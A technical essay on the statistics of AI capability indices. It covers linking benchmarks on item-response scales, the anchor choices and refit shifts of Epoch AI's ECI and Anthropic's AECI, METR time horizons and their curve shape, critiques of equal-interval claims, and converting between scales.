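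If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up, so three errors of 0.75 logits make 2.25 logits. This could happen if each generation of models has had extra practice at the kind of problem in the next benchmark. Stretches multiply along the chain, so if each of three stretches is 10% too large, distances on the last benchmark are 33% too large.

Test developers have long used such chains in schools, where they call the method vertical scaling. Children in third and seventh grade take different reading tests, so developers give neighbouring grades some items in common and link the tests grade by grade. Kolen and Brennan's *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, the standard textbook on the subject, explains that the resulting scale depends on the tests' content, how the data were collected and the statistical method.

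Briggs and Weeks (2009), in *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, built eight vertical scales from the same reading results, which came from two groups of Colorado pupils who between them covered grades 3 to 7. The scales differed in the response model, the linking procedure and the method of estimating ability. All eight showed growth slowing in the higher grades, but the amount of growth depended on how far each combination of choices stretched or compressed the scale.

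The Colorado results covered a whole state's pupils, while an AI scale may have only three link models. Linking choices could change measured growth even in Colorado, so evaluators should expect them to change measured AI progress at least as much. All reasonable methods may still show the same direction of change in the pace of progress, as they did in Colorado, but evaluators should report a range for the size of that change.

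### How the ECI joins its benchmarks

Epoch AI uses one joint fit to link the ECI's benchmarks, which range from WinoGrande to FrontierMath's top tier. No model needs informative scores at both ends of that range, because benchmarks of medium difficulty connect the two. Because the fit is joint, a model's ECI value may shift slightly when new data arrive, even if its own results stay the same, as Epoch AI notes in its *FAQ*.

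Ho and colleagues provide an example of such a shift. Their main fit leaves out models released before 2023, for which results are sparse. When they added about 100 older scores, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank from 1.05 to 0.99 units, although neither model had any new results. This 6% change is small, but it shows that adding old data at one end of a joint scale can change distances at the other.

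The choice of benchmarks makes a larger difference. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale to 100 random selections of benchmarks and calculated the yearly rate of progress each time. The median rate was close to the rate from the full fit, but 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, or roughly a fifth either way. Some of this spread reflects how the paper sets the unit, but even a scale with dozens of benchmarks may have a stretch error of about that size.

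Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This also helps keep the links between benchmarks reliable, because every model that qualifies has informative results on several benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues required less overlap, the estimated abilities were broadly similar, but more of them were implausibly high or low.

Epoch AI keeps the old and new versions of FrontierMath in the index as separate benchmarks, but if a model has taken both versions of a tier, only the new score enters the fit. This avoids counting nearly the same questions twice. It also leaves no model linking the two versions of a tier directly, so the fit has to connect them through models' scores on other benchmarks. Keeping both scores at half weight would preserve the direct link, but it would also keep the old version's errors.

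The ECI's Bayesian intervals include uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, so they cover linking error as long as a single ability number describes the models well. Epoch AI says that ability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the fit, so a simple sampler needs about 12,000 draws per chain. This is likely when few models link the benchmarks, because the estimates for a group of models and the benchmarks they take can then shift up or down together without fitting the data much worse. The separate intervals for two new models are therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty of the difference between them, and an evaluator should calculate that difference within each draw.

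### How Anthropic builds the AECI

Anthropic has a different linking problem, since most of its benchmarks are private. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduces the AECI, an adaptation of Epoch AI's method. The data set has about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic fits the public and internal results together so that they share a scale. It counts a model with and without written-out reasoning as two models, which is sensible for linking because the two versions have different abilities.

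Anthropic explains that the link between the two halves relies on a small number of overlapping evaluations and models, so AECI values are not directly comparable with public ECI values. Two recent Claude models may share dozens of internal benchmarks, so an error in the link would shift both their scores together. The link matters much more when comparing a Claude model with another developer's model, or a new Claude model with an old one that has mainly public results.

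Specialisation could make the link less accurate, since Claude models did better on coding than the public fit predicted. If most of the link models are Claude models and most of the linking benchmarks test coding, the fit will overestimate the models' general ability and place the internal benchmarks too high on the shared scale. Using link models from several developers would reduce this risk, but a company may not want to run its private tests on competitors' systems.

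Anthropic also found that most of its benchmarks lie below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, so few of them could measure the model precisely. Its error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and are probably too narrow. For a simple average, results from random 80% subsamples vary only half as much as results from fresh samples of benchmarks would. Unless Anthropic corrects for this, the true intervals could be about twice as wide. The refits also all use the same models, so they can't reveal an error that all the link models share.

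Two later publications show how a global refit changes past values. Anthropic published the first set of values in July 2026 with Claude Opus 5 and the second in September with Claude Mythos 5.1, after adding more benchmarks.

| Model | AECI in July | Benchmarks | AECI in September | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 67 | 159.5 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 40 | 160.7 | 64 |
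| Claude Mythos 5.1 | none | none | 162.0 | 46 |

The values of the two older models fell by 1.8 and 1.4 points. Anthropic correctly notes that such shifts are well within its error bars, as the September interval for Mythos 5 alone runs from 156.3 to 165.5. But the shifts are larger than the gap between the leading models. Comparing the September value of Mythos 5.1 with the July value of Opus 5 would make the newer model look slightly weaker, although it is 1.3 points ahead in the September fit.

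Most of the movement was common to both models, as expected when a refit moves connected models together. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 grew by only half a point, from 0.8 to 1.3. AECI values are therefore safe to compare only within the same published fit.

### One old model across 17 items

Many scales lack a model that stays in use long enough to connect several generations of benchmarks, but Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) had some. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, they studied how quickly AI models lose market share, which required a stable measure of ability. They took their benchmark results from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that runs the same benchmarks on most available models.

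Artificial Analysis also publishes a composite index, but has changed its scale at least five times without changing the name. After each change, the typical model kept between 56% and 88% of its previous score. Even at 88% each time, five changes would leave an unchanged model with 53% of its original score, so strong models would appear to get worse to anyone who read the raw index over two years.

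Zhang and colleagues fitted an item-response scale to 733 model versions and 40 items, with each benchmark as an item. They treated a benchmark as a new item if its scores changed for more than half of the models between two dates and the typical change was at least one percentage point. This is a good rule because a revised benchmark that keeps its old name can otherwise introduce a false link. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o has results on 17 of the 40 items, which date from 2024 to 2026, so it connects the early benchmarks to the late ones without a long chain of intermediate models.

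The method assumes that a model version's ability never changes. This is reasonable when the weights stay the same, and Zhang and colleagues count updated weights as a separate version. Some of the 17 items may not make useful links, though. GPT-4o presumably scores low on many tests designed for the models of 2026, and the fit treats any score below 0.5% as 0.5%, so very different abilities could produce the same recorded score. An evaluator who relies on one long-lived model should count only the items on which that model scores well above zero.

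As a check, Zhang and colleagues also chained the composite index across its changes of scale. They regressed its logarithm on one effect for each model and one for each date, which treats each change of scale as a common factor for all models. The chained index and the item-response scale had a rank correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that the order of the models is right, but it doesn't test the spacing between them, because doubling every distance in the top half of one scale would leave the rank correlation unchanged.

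### Checks and remedies

Leaving out one link model at a time is the quickest check. In the earlier example with Warm's method, the three differences were 3.7, 3.2 and 4.1, so leaving out one model gives a shift between 3.45 and 3.9. This close agreement could be chance, since three differences with a standard error of 1.3 each would agree at least this closely about one time in nine. Estimators that pull extreme values towards the middle also make the differences look more alike than they are. The evaluator should therefore report the larger of the calculated linking error and the one implied by leaving models out.

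It also helps to leave out all the models from one developer, or all the benchmarks of one type, because similar models share errors that removing only one of them won't expose. Anthropic did this for the AECI by dropping groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the scale at each past release date using only the data available then, which separates a model's score at release from changes caused by later results. Anthropic used both checks to test the AECI's trend, but they would be equally useful for testing each new model's position on the scale.

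A more direct remedy is to run older models on the new items. A few passes by a mid-scale model are more informative than another near-perfect record on the old items, and the evaluator can focus on the easier new items, where passes are likely. But Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a model version after about 16 months, after which outsiders can no longer test it. Models with published weights remain available, so an evaluator should include several of them among the link models from the start.

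A link model's runs on the old and new benchmarks should use the same software and the same amount of thinking time. The ECI uses each model's best score whatever the settings, so the old score may come from a short run and the new one from a much longer run. The fit will then underestimate the new benchmark's difficulty because the extra thinking time raised the score.

The best long-term solution is a bridging set, a group of items of medium difficulty that the evaluator gives to every model. If ten models link the old benchmark to the bridging set with an error of 0.23 logits, and ten stronger models link the bridging set to the new benchmark with the same error, the combined error is 0.33 logits. That is less than half the error of a single link through three models at the ceiling.

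Existing benchmarks with shallow slopes can help with this linking. On WeirdML, models with ECIs from about 128 to 163 should score between 20% and 80%, compared with about 139 to 152 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML is worse at separating two similar models, but it can link models several generations apart.

If items from a bridging set leak into training data, newer models score too high on it, and the evaluator then places the new benchmark, and every model measured on it, too high on the ability scale. The items should stay private, and the evaluator should replace a few of them at each extension while keeping enough old ones to preserve the link.

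## Fixing the zero and the unit of the scale

Once the old and new items share an axis, its zero and unit must still be chosen. Fixing two values, such as the positions of two models, sets both. The choice of values is a convention, but it affects how far published numbers move when the data change, especially at the top of the scale.

### What can serve as an anchor

The simplest way to fix the zero and the unit is to assign fixed values to two reference models. Readers may have used these models, and anyone can look up their scores. However, the scale then depends on the models' particular strengths and weaknesses. If a reference model is unusually good at coding, adding coding benchmarks raises its position relative to other models. Because its published value can't change, the other models appear to get weaker.

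Anchoring the scale to a fixed set of old items avoids depending on any one model. Ho and colleagues anchored their original scale to a single benchmark, WinoGrande, so a 5% error in its estimated slope stretches or shrinks every distance on the scale by 5%. Averaging over many items reduces this error. However, old items can leak into training data, and the best models pass nearly all of them.

A third option is the average of a population. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that IQ works this way, with the mean set by convention at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. But the population of AI models keeps changing. Suppose 100 models average 150 and developers release 20 more at 170. The average rises by 3.3 points, so an evaluator who resets it to 150 lowers every older model's score by 3.3 points. A fixed reference group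 avoids this.

Human working time gives the scale a unit that people already understand. Nguyen and Fithian call the general method "capability anchoring" and trace the idea to the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading. The evaluator first estimates abilities and difficulties from the results alone, then fits a curve that relates difficulty to an outside quantity such as human time. Each AI model's score is the human time that corresponds, on this curve, to items the model has an even chance of solving. This works only if time and difficulty are closely related.

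The evaluator can also test people on the same items and mark tiers such as "average adult" and "committee of experts" on the axis. Many readers want this comparison, but people and AI models find different things hard.

### The ECI's two reference models

Epoch AI first fits the ECI on a raw scale on which the benchmarks' average difficulty is 0 and the geometric mean of their slopes is 1. These averages are unsuitable for publication because they move with the selection of benchmarks. Adding a benchmark six raw units above the average to a set of 59 would lower every model's raw value by 0.1. Epoch AI removes such shifts by converting the raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

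ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_S) / (C_G − C_S)

Here C is a model's raw ability, C_S is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and C_G is GPT-5's. The scale defines the raw gap between C_S and C_G as 20 points, whatever its size.

A model with an ECI of 180 lies 50 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 2.5 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Suppose the fit places GPT-5 too low, making the estimated gap 5% too small, but places the other two models correctly. The model's ECI becomes 130 + 50/0.95 = 182.6. If the gap is 5% too large, the result is 177.6. A 5% error in the gap therefore moves this model by about 2.5 points. Misplacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a smaller effect because it also changes the distance in the numerator. If the gap were 5% too small because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was placed too high, the result would be 181.6.

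The further a model lies from the anchors, the more the anchors' errors affect its scaled score. The table assumes that each anchor's raw position has an independent standard error equivalent to one ECI point, and leaves out the error in the model's own position.

| Model's ECI | Standard error from the anchors |
|---|---|
| 140 | 0.7 |
| 166 | 2.0 |
| 180 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 4.3 |

Epoch AI's intervals include the anchor error because it converts each draw from its Bayesian fit to the scale separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 come out at exactly 130 and 150 in every draw, so their own intervals have zero width, and the interval for any other model shows how uncertain its distance from those two is. Most of the anchor error cancels in a comparison of two new models. If the estimated gap between the reference models is 5% too small, a four-point lead at the top of the scale becomes 4.2 points.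 The error matters much more for a claim that a model has passed a fixed value such as 180.

Moving the anchors up to the frontier can increase the anchor error, because the best models are also the hardest to place precisely on the scale. Suppose the anchors were models at 150 and 170, with standard errors of 1 and 3 points. The anchor error for a model at 180 would be 4.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the present pair. Keeping the lower anchor at 130 and moving the upper one to a model at 160 with a standard error of 1.5 would give an error of 2.6 points. A good upper anchor is therefore the strongest model that still fails a fair share of the items on many benchmarks.

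GPT-5 was a reasonable choice by that standard. In an early version of the index, Epoch AI listed GPT-5's medium setting at 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 25% on the lower tiers of FrontierMath. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 7% and 1% on the same tests, which is too low to measure the gap between the anchors precisely, so that estimate has to come from other benchmarks. Averaging five models for each anchor would reduce the anchor error at 180 from 2.9 points to 1.3 if the models' errors were independent, but any errors they share would remain.

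### Which Sonnet, and which GPT-5?

Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. In the early version of the index, Epoch AI put the first at 130.00, as intended, and the second at 133.59. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic mixed them up in its first AECI chart, placing the October model at 130, and corrected this when it released Claude Opus 4.7. With GPT-5 still at 150, the same mistake on the public index would stretch the 16.4 points between the October model and GPT-5 to 20. Every other distance would also grow by 22%, so a model at 180 would appear at 186.6.

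The upper anchor has changed too, which readers could miss because it appears as "GPT-5 = 150" in both versions. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 150 to GPT-5 at its medium thinking setting. The high setting had its own entry, at 149.63, even though it did slightly better on both of the mathematics tests above. Epoch AI now combines a model's settings and takes the best score on each benchmark, so GPT-5's combined entry scores at least as high as the medium setting on every benchmark and should score higher on some. If it were one point stronger overall and other models gained nothing from the new rule, a model previously at 180 would drop to 177.6. Other models do gain, so the real effect could be a rise or a drop.

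### Refits and dated versions

The ECI has grown from 147 models and 39 benchmarks in its early version to 264 and 59 today. Each joint refit can change every model's score except those of the two anchors. Suppose new benchmark results show that GPT-5 is one point stronger, relative to all the other models, than it was in the old fit. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so GPT-6 Astra falls from 166 to 164.3 and an old model at 115 rises to 115.7, although neither has a new result.

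Epoch AI's rough plan at the index's launch was to keep the values of 130 and 150 as it added benchmarks, but it says in its FAQ that it may revisit them. One reader of the launch post asked how the index would work once today's benchmarks are all saturated, and suggested extending it back before 2023 as a test. This is a good suggestion because those older benchmarks have already been saturated and replaced, so an evaluator could see how consistent the scale stays as one set replaces another. The test would be difficult, though, because few results exist from those years.

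A live index should use the latest data, but a published claim needs a fixed version. The publisher should date each version and keep its scores, exclusion rules, code and anchors together, with the exact release and setting of each reference model. Listing the same models' old and new values side by side in each new version lets readers distinguish the effects of a refit from real progress. Fixed versions matter most when a company or regulator ties a rule to a number. Without one, a rule that applies above "ECI 170" could start or stop applying to a model because somebody added a benchmark.

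ECI and AECI values can't be compared, even if both scales use the same two reference models, because Anthropic fits the AECI largely to internal benchmarks with only a sparse link to the public ones. One commenter on Lewis's essay compares this to two thermometers that work on different physical principles. They can agree at 0°C and 100°C, because their makers calibrated them at those points, and disagree at every other temperature. Claude Mythos 5.1's AECI of 162.0 and GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 therefore don't show that OpenAI's model is four points ahead. To measure the gap, an evaluator would have to include both models in one fit, with enough shared benchmarks to connect them.

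### Does human time keep the same meaning?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a ten-point gain should be as impressive from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110. METR's tasks allow a partial check of this kind of claim, because each task has a record of the time humans take and results from many AI models. If every tenfold increase in human time meant the same increase in difficulty for AI, a plot of difficulty against the logarithm of time would be a straight line.

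METR's usual curve assumes that line. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a flexible curve, a monotone spline, that can bend but never fall:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b f(log t)

Here t is human time, a is the AI model's ability, b is a slope that all models share, and f is the spline that converts time into difficulty. The fit uses 228 tasks and 26 AI models. A second version also gives each task and each family of tasks its own deviation from the curve, and allows repeated attempts at a task to succeed or fail together.

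The spline is nearly straight except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, a tenfold increase in human time adds much less difficulty than the 1.4 logits it adds on METR's straight line (slope 0.6). When Nguyen and Fithian held out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted their results, both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The three fits nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the spline changes the chart more for earlier models than for the strongest current ones.

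Difficulty changes little between 2 and 30 minutes, which weakens the case for extending the chart by assumption. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why tasks longer than about 30 hours should continue the straight line. If difficulty were just as flat between 40 and 400 hours, a small gain in ability could move a model's horizon from 40 to 400 hours, and the chart would show a huge leap. If difficulty rose steeply instead, a large gain would barely move the horizon. An evaluator who fits only METR's usual curve would not notice the flat stretch or the steep one.

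### Lewis's objection to equal intervals

Lewis argues that no available scale of AI capability has equal intervals. Without equal intervals, he says, nobody can establish that progress is accelerating, slowing down or exponential, because all three are claims about the size of the steps in capability. The scores show that one model is better than another, but the distance between them comes from a statistical assumption.

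On the ECI, that assumption is the logistic curve, but other curves fit about as well. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

Lewis considers this a relatively minor problem for the overall picture, because the ranks of the ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the values themselves. The problem is larger at the ceiling, where two curves that fit the data almost equally well give very different distances between the best models. On the logistic curve, going from 95% to 98% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 72%. On the straight line, the first gain is only about a seventh of the second.

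Lewis's main concern is the benchmarks. The fit assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which may only be shifted or stretched. If the shapes can vary freely, the results determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. People also design new benchmarks to separate the models they expect next, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. He suspects that new reasoning tests biased the scale towards what reasoning models do well, but concedes that the data would look the same if the new tests were simply steeper and the fit had handled them correctly.

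Time horizons have a true zero, but Lewis thinks they give absurd results when read as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had about 12. On that reading, the seven-hour difference would make one version update a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this result and turns the exponential curve into a straight line. METR's data don't determine whether the horizon or its logarithm measures capability itself.

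The best reply is to define the unit by what it predicts. On a Rasch scale, a one-logit gain in ability multiplies a model's odds of passing any item by about 2.7, wherever the model starts. Lewis accepts that this gives equal intervals. The ECI has a weaker version of this property, because the factor is constant within each benchmark but differs between benchmarks. A ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving an ARC-AGI puzzle by about 8 and a WeirdML problem by about 2.2, whether the model starts at 130 or 150. An evaluator can use new results to test whether each factor stays constant.

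Nguyen and Fithian provide further support, though they did not set out to answer Lewis. Their second model estimates each AI's ability without needing to convert it into human time. After they adjusted the zero and unit of these abilities to match METR's published horizons, the abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Equal steps on METR's logarithmic chart are therefore close to equal steps in the log-odds of passing its tasks. The two calculations use the same results, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that the chart's spacing isn't just a result of measuring in hours.

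Lewis's objection still applies to claims about "capability" in general, because the odds of passing software tasks are not the same as usefulness or intelligence.

The reply is also weakest for models near the maximum score. A ten-point gain on the scale should take a model from 98% to 99.75% on ARC-AGI, and one or two faulty puzzles would hide the difference. The practical remedy is to calculate the gap between top models under a second plausible curve as well and report both results.

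### Human tiers as anchors

A Bayesian extension of the ECI treats nine tiers of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. Its single-axis version keeps the two reference models at 130 and 150 but leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI. Putting them back would raise human scores relative to those of AI models, so how high the human tiers score depends partly on which benchmarks the analysts include.

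The fuller version replaces the single axis with four: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark draws on the four skills in different proportions. The four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one did. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the fit did not produce a single answer until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last.

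Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six, while fitting the scores equally well. On the agentic axis, those four runs placed people so much lower that AI models would soon pass every tier, while the other six placed the best models of late August 2026 only at about the level of a skilled generalist. Human anchors this uncertain can't fix the unit of a scale, though they can still help readers interpret it.

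Human anchors help most where people still outperform the models, because an anchor above the best model lets the evaluator interpolate between two known points instead of extrapolating. On the puzzle axis, the best models in August were below every human tier except the average adult. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September suggests that such anchors may not stay above the best models for long.

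On the science axis, every model since 2023 is above all nine tiers. The science benchmarks reward breadth of recall, which favours AI models. A skilled generalist scores 22% on the hardest GPQA questions, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The distance between two models above the highest tier depends entirely on AI results, not on human anchors.

Human working time has a related problem, because it depends on whose time the evaluator measures. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from METR's codebase. If one group is faster than another by the same factor on every task, switching groups moves the zero of the logarithmic scale but does not change the unit. If the factor grows with difficulty, as it probably does for tasks that some people could never finish, the unit changes too. Lewis asks how long an average physicist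 would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915, and an evaluator could not measure a time in hours for tasks like that.

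## Estimating ability from other evidence when harder items are missing

Writing, checking and linking harder items takes months, and a new model may be released before they are ready. In the meantime, an evaluator can study how the model solved the items it passed, convert its position from another scale, or use a measurement from its training. Each method relies on a relationship with ability that held for earlier models but may not hold for the new one.

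### How models solve items they all pass

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether differences between models' transcripts (the records of what each model wrote and which tools it used) reveal ability that their scores no longer show. For example, two models can get the same score on a task even if one goes straight to the answer and the other reaches it after several dead ends.

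The researchers simulated a ceiling with past data. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as references for the next. Items that the three strongest reference models all passed formed the saturated set, and the rest formed a harder set. An item-response fit to the harder set gave each new model's actual ability. They then tried to predict that ability using only the new model's correct transcripts on the saturated items. The main test covered 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

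The best method was pairwise judging, in which an AI judge compares two transcripts for signs of greater capability. The Bradley–Terry model is one standard way to turn such comparisons into scores. It sets the log-odds that model A beats model B equal to the difference between their scores, which is the Rasch equation with a second model in place of the item. The scores can then be converted to the ability scale using the known abilities of the reference models.

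The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions. The baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the reference models.

| Domain | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall, pairwise judging reduced the squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, a factor of 5.3. The improvement is smaller in units of ability, where the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. An estimate with a typical error of 0.5 is still useful. If the study's unit is close to a logit, an evaluator would need about 16 well-matched items to match that accuracy.

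The baseline is easy to beat, though. It gives new models the average of those from the previous half-year, so most of its predictions are too low because new models are usually better. A forecast from release dates alone would be a harder test. Under the study's significance test, which also penalises unstable predictions, pairwise judging clearly beat the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity.

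Asking a judge to score one transcript at a time worked much less well (squared error of 1.01), as did using simple features such as length and writing style (0.86). This suggests that the useful information is in how a model approaches the problem, and that a judge sees it more easily when comparing attempts.

Much of that information is in the model's written-out reasoning. Hiding the reasoning raised the squared error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Hiding tool use raised it from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding. Developers of closed models seldom show outsiders the full reasoning, so the researchers relied largely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They also tested six closed models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reasoning hidden for every model. Pairwise judging beat the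 baseline on all six. This is encouraging, but six models in one domain are too few to establish how well the method would work on closed models in general.

The method was also unreliable over time. The researchers repeated the science and mathematics tests for each half-year back to early 2024, and pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of the ten tests. The worst failure came in early 2025, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new way of training had changed what a capable model's transcript looked like. In mathematics, the judges placed five of these models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text only about halved the error, so the unfamiliar text explained only part of it.

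Within the range tested, the error was no larger for models further above the strongest reference model. But the judge's scores also have a ceiling, because a model that won every comparison would have an infinite Bradley–Terry score, just as a model that passes every item has an infinite ability estimate. The method also needs reference models of known ability, and when models reach the benchmark's ceiling, the newest reference models may lack finite estimates too. An evaluator should first test the judge on a recent model that already has a good estimate, and should distrust its scores for any model trained in a new way.

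### Converting one scale into another

An evaluator can also predict a model's time horizon from its ECI. The usual method is to take models that have both values and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, h:

ln h = a + b × ECI

The table applies this to six models. The ECIs come from Epoch AI, and the horizons are METR's values on the TH1.1 suite, before the March 2026 correction.

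| Model | ECI | Horizon in minutes | Horizon on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 | 57 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 121 | 155 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 212 | 272 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 320 | 270 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 870 | 705 |

The fit gives a = −23.1 and b = 0.191, so the horizon doubles about every 3.6 ECI points. The line accounts for nearly 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, mostly because of the large gap between GPT-4o and the other models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have nearly the same ECI, but one has a horizon 50% longer than the other's.

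GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 166, is 11 points above the last model in the table. The line predicts a horizon of about 97 hours, with a 95% prediction interval from 39 to 243. This ECI comes from a slightly later fit, but a one-point difference would change the prediction by only a fifth. On METR's newer suite, the model's horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours, at the bottom of the prediction interval. The close fit in the table is therefore weak evidence of accuracy above it.

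The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the ECI, which grows as a model approaches the ceiling. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and on this line the upper end corresponds to a horizon 3.4 times as long as the lower end. Converting to hours can't remove a ceiling from the original scale, and it adds the errors in METR's human times.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does the same with the AECI, using values read off Anthropic's chart, and again the line for the 50% horizon accounts for more than 99% of the variation. It predicts these horizons:

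| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 h | 2.6 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 h | 5.5 h |

METR later reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The prediction of 40.3 hours falls within that interval, but so would predictions of 10 or 50 hours. The post anticipated this problem and pointed out that METR could still measure the 80% horizons. A prediction of 5.5 hours tests the conversion much better because METR has many tasks of that length.

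For Opus 4.7, the line fitted to public ECIs gives a time horizon of about 14 hours, compared with 18.8 hours from the AECI. An AECI is not interchangeable with an ECI, so it does not belong in a line fitted to ECIs. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, quotes an AECI of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, and a commenter there gives Epoch AI's value as 173. On the line fitted to public ECIs, that 6.4-point difference alone would make the estimated horizon 3.4 times too long.

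Errors in estimated benchmark difficulty also carry over into estimates of ability. In February 2026, a forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI, refitted it, and used eight models that METR had measured to predict horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Each new model had three or four scores, and the two shared only one benchmark. The first fit placed Opus 4.6 far above the 7.9 hours that the forecaster's followers had guessed, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The forecaster suspected that developers had chosen to publish flattering scores, and guessed 8.7 hours instead.

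Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores. Adding it to the fit made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, look harder. Opus 4.6 had no new results, but its predicted horizon fell slightly below GPT-5.3 Codex's and well below the 11 hours predicted for Gemini. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so the extra data moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Before publishing a converted horizon, an evaluator should leave out each recent model in turn, repeat the ability fit and the conversion, and report the range of results.

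### Converted horizons and work inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that converted horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. In Naam's comparison, mentioned earlier, the horizons converted from the ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's at 80% success. Naam took the internal figures from OpenAI's research pages and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

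Those ratios compare each company's internal results with the converted horizon of a matching model. Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the same kind of internal data with a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. The matched ratios are a fairer test of the conversion because the larger ones combine the gap between benchmarks and real work with the gap between the best model and the company's own.

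One of three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, since it covers much besides software and research. That can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-6 Astra's ECI on software engineering benchmarks alone is two points below its general ECI, and using the lower score shortens the converted horizon by about a third.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could explain some of the ratio of 133, but not the ratio of 33, which uses only OpenAI's results. Naam has little internal data from Anthropic to compare, and says the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on its research.

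The objection about impossible tasks matters because such tasks could in principle explain everything. Some tasks that employees give an agent may rest on a mistaken idea or require information that nobody wrote down. If 17.5% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 97% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, this would make the 80% horizon 32 times shorter but only halve the 50% horizon.

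OpenAI's results on longer tasks help test this explanation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If impossible tasks explained the whole gap, the agents should have completed about 73% of these research tasks. An ordinary curve with no impossible tasks predicts 49%, using Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI. The 46% and the 16 minutes may come from the same records, so the close match doesn't confirm Naam's figure. It does suggest that impossible tasks explain only a small part of the gap, unless they are much more common among long tasks than short ones.

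Most of the gap probably comes from the differences already described in how messy the work is and how well the people being timed know the code. Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work, even within OpenAI. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If those tasks were equally long, the difference would correspond to a factor of more than 50 in time horizon, which is larger than the gap Naam found.

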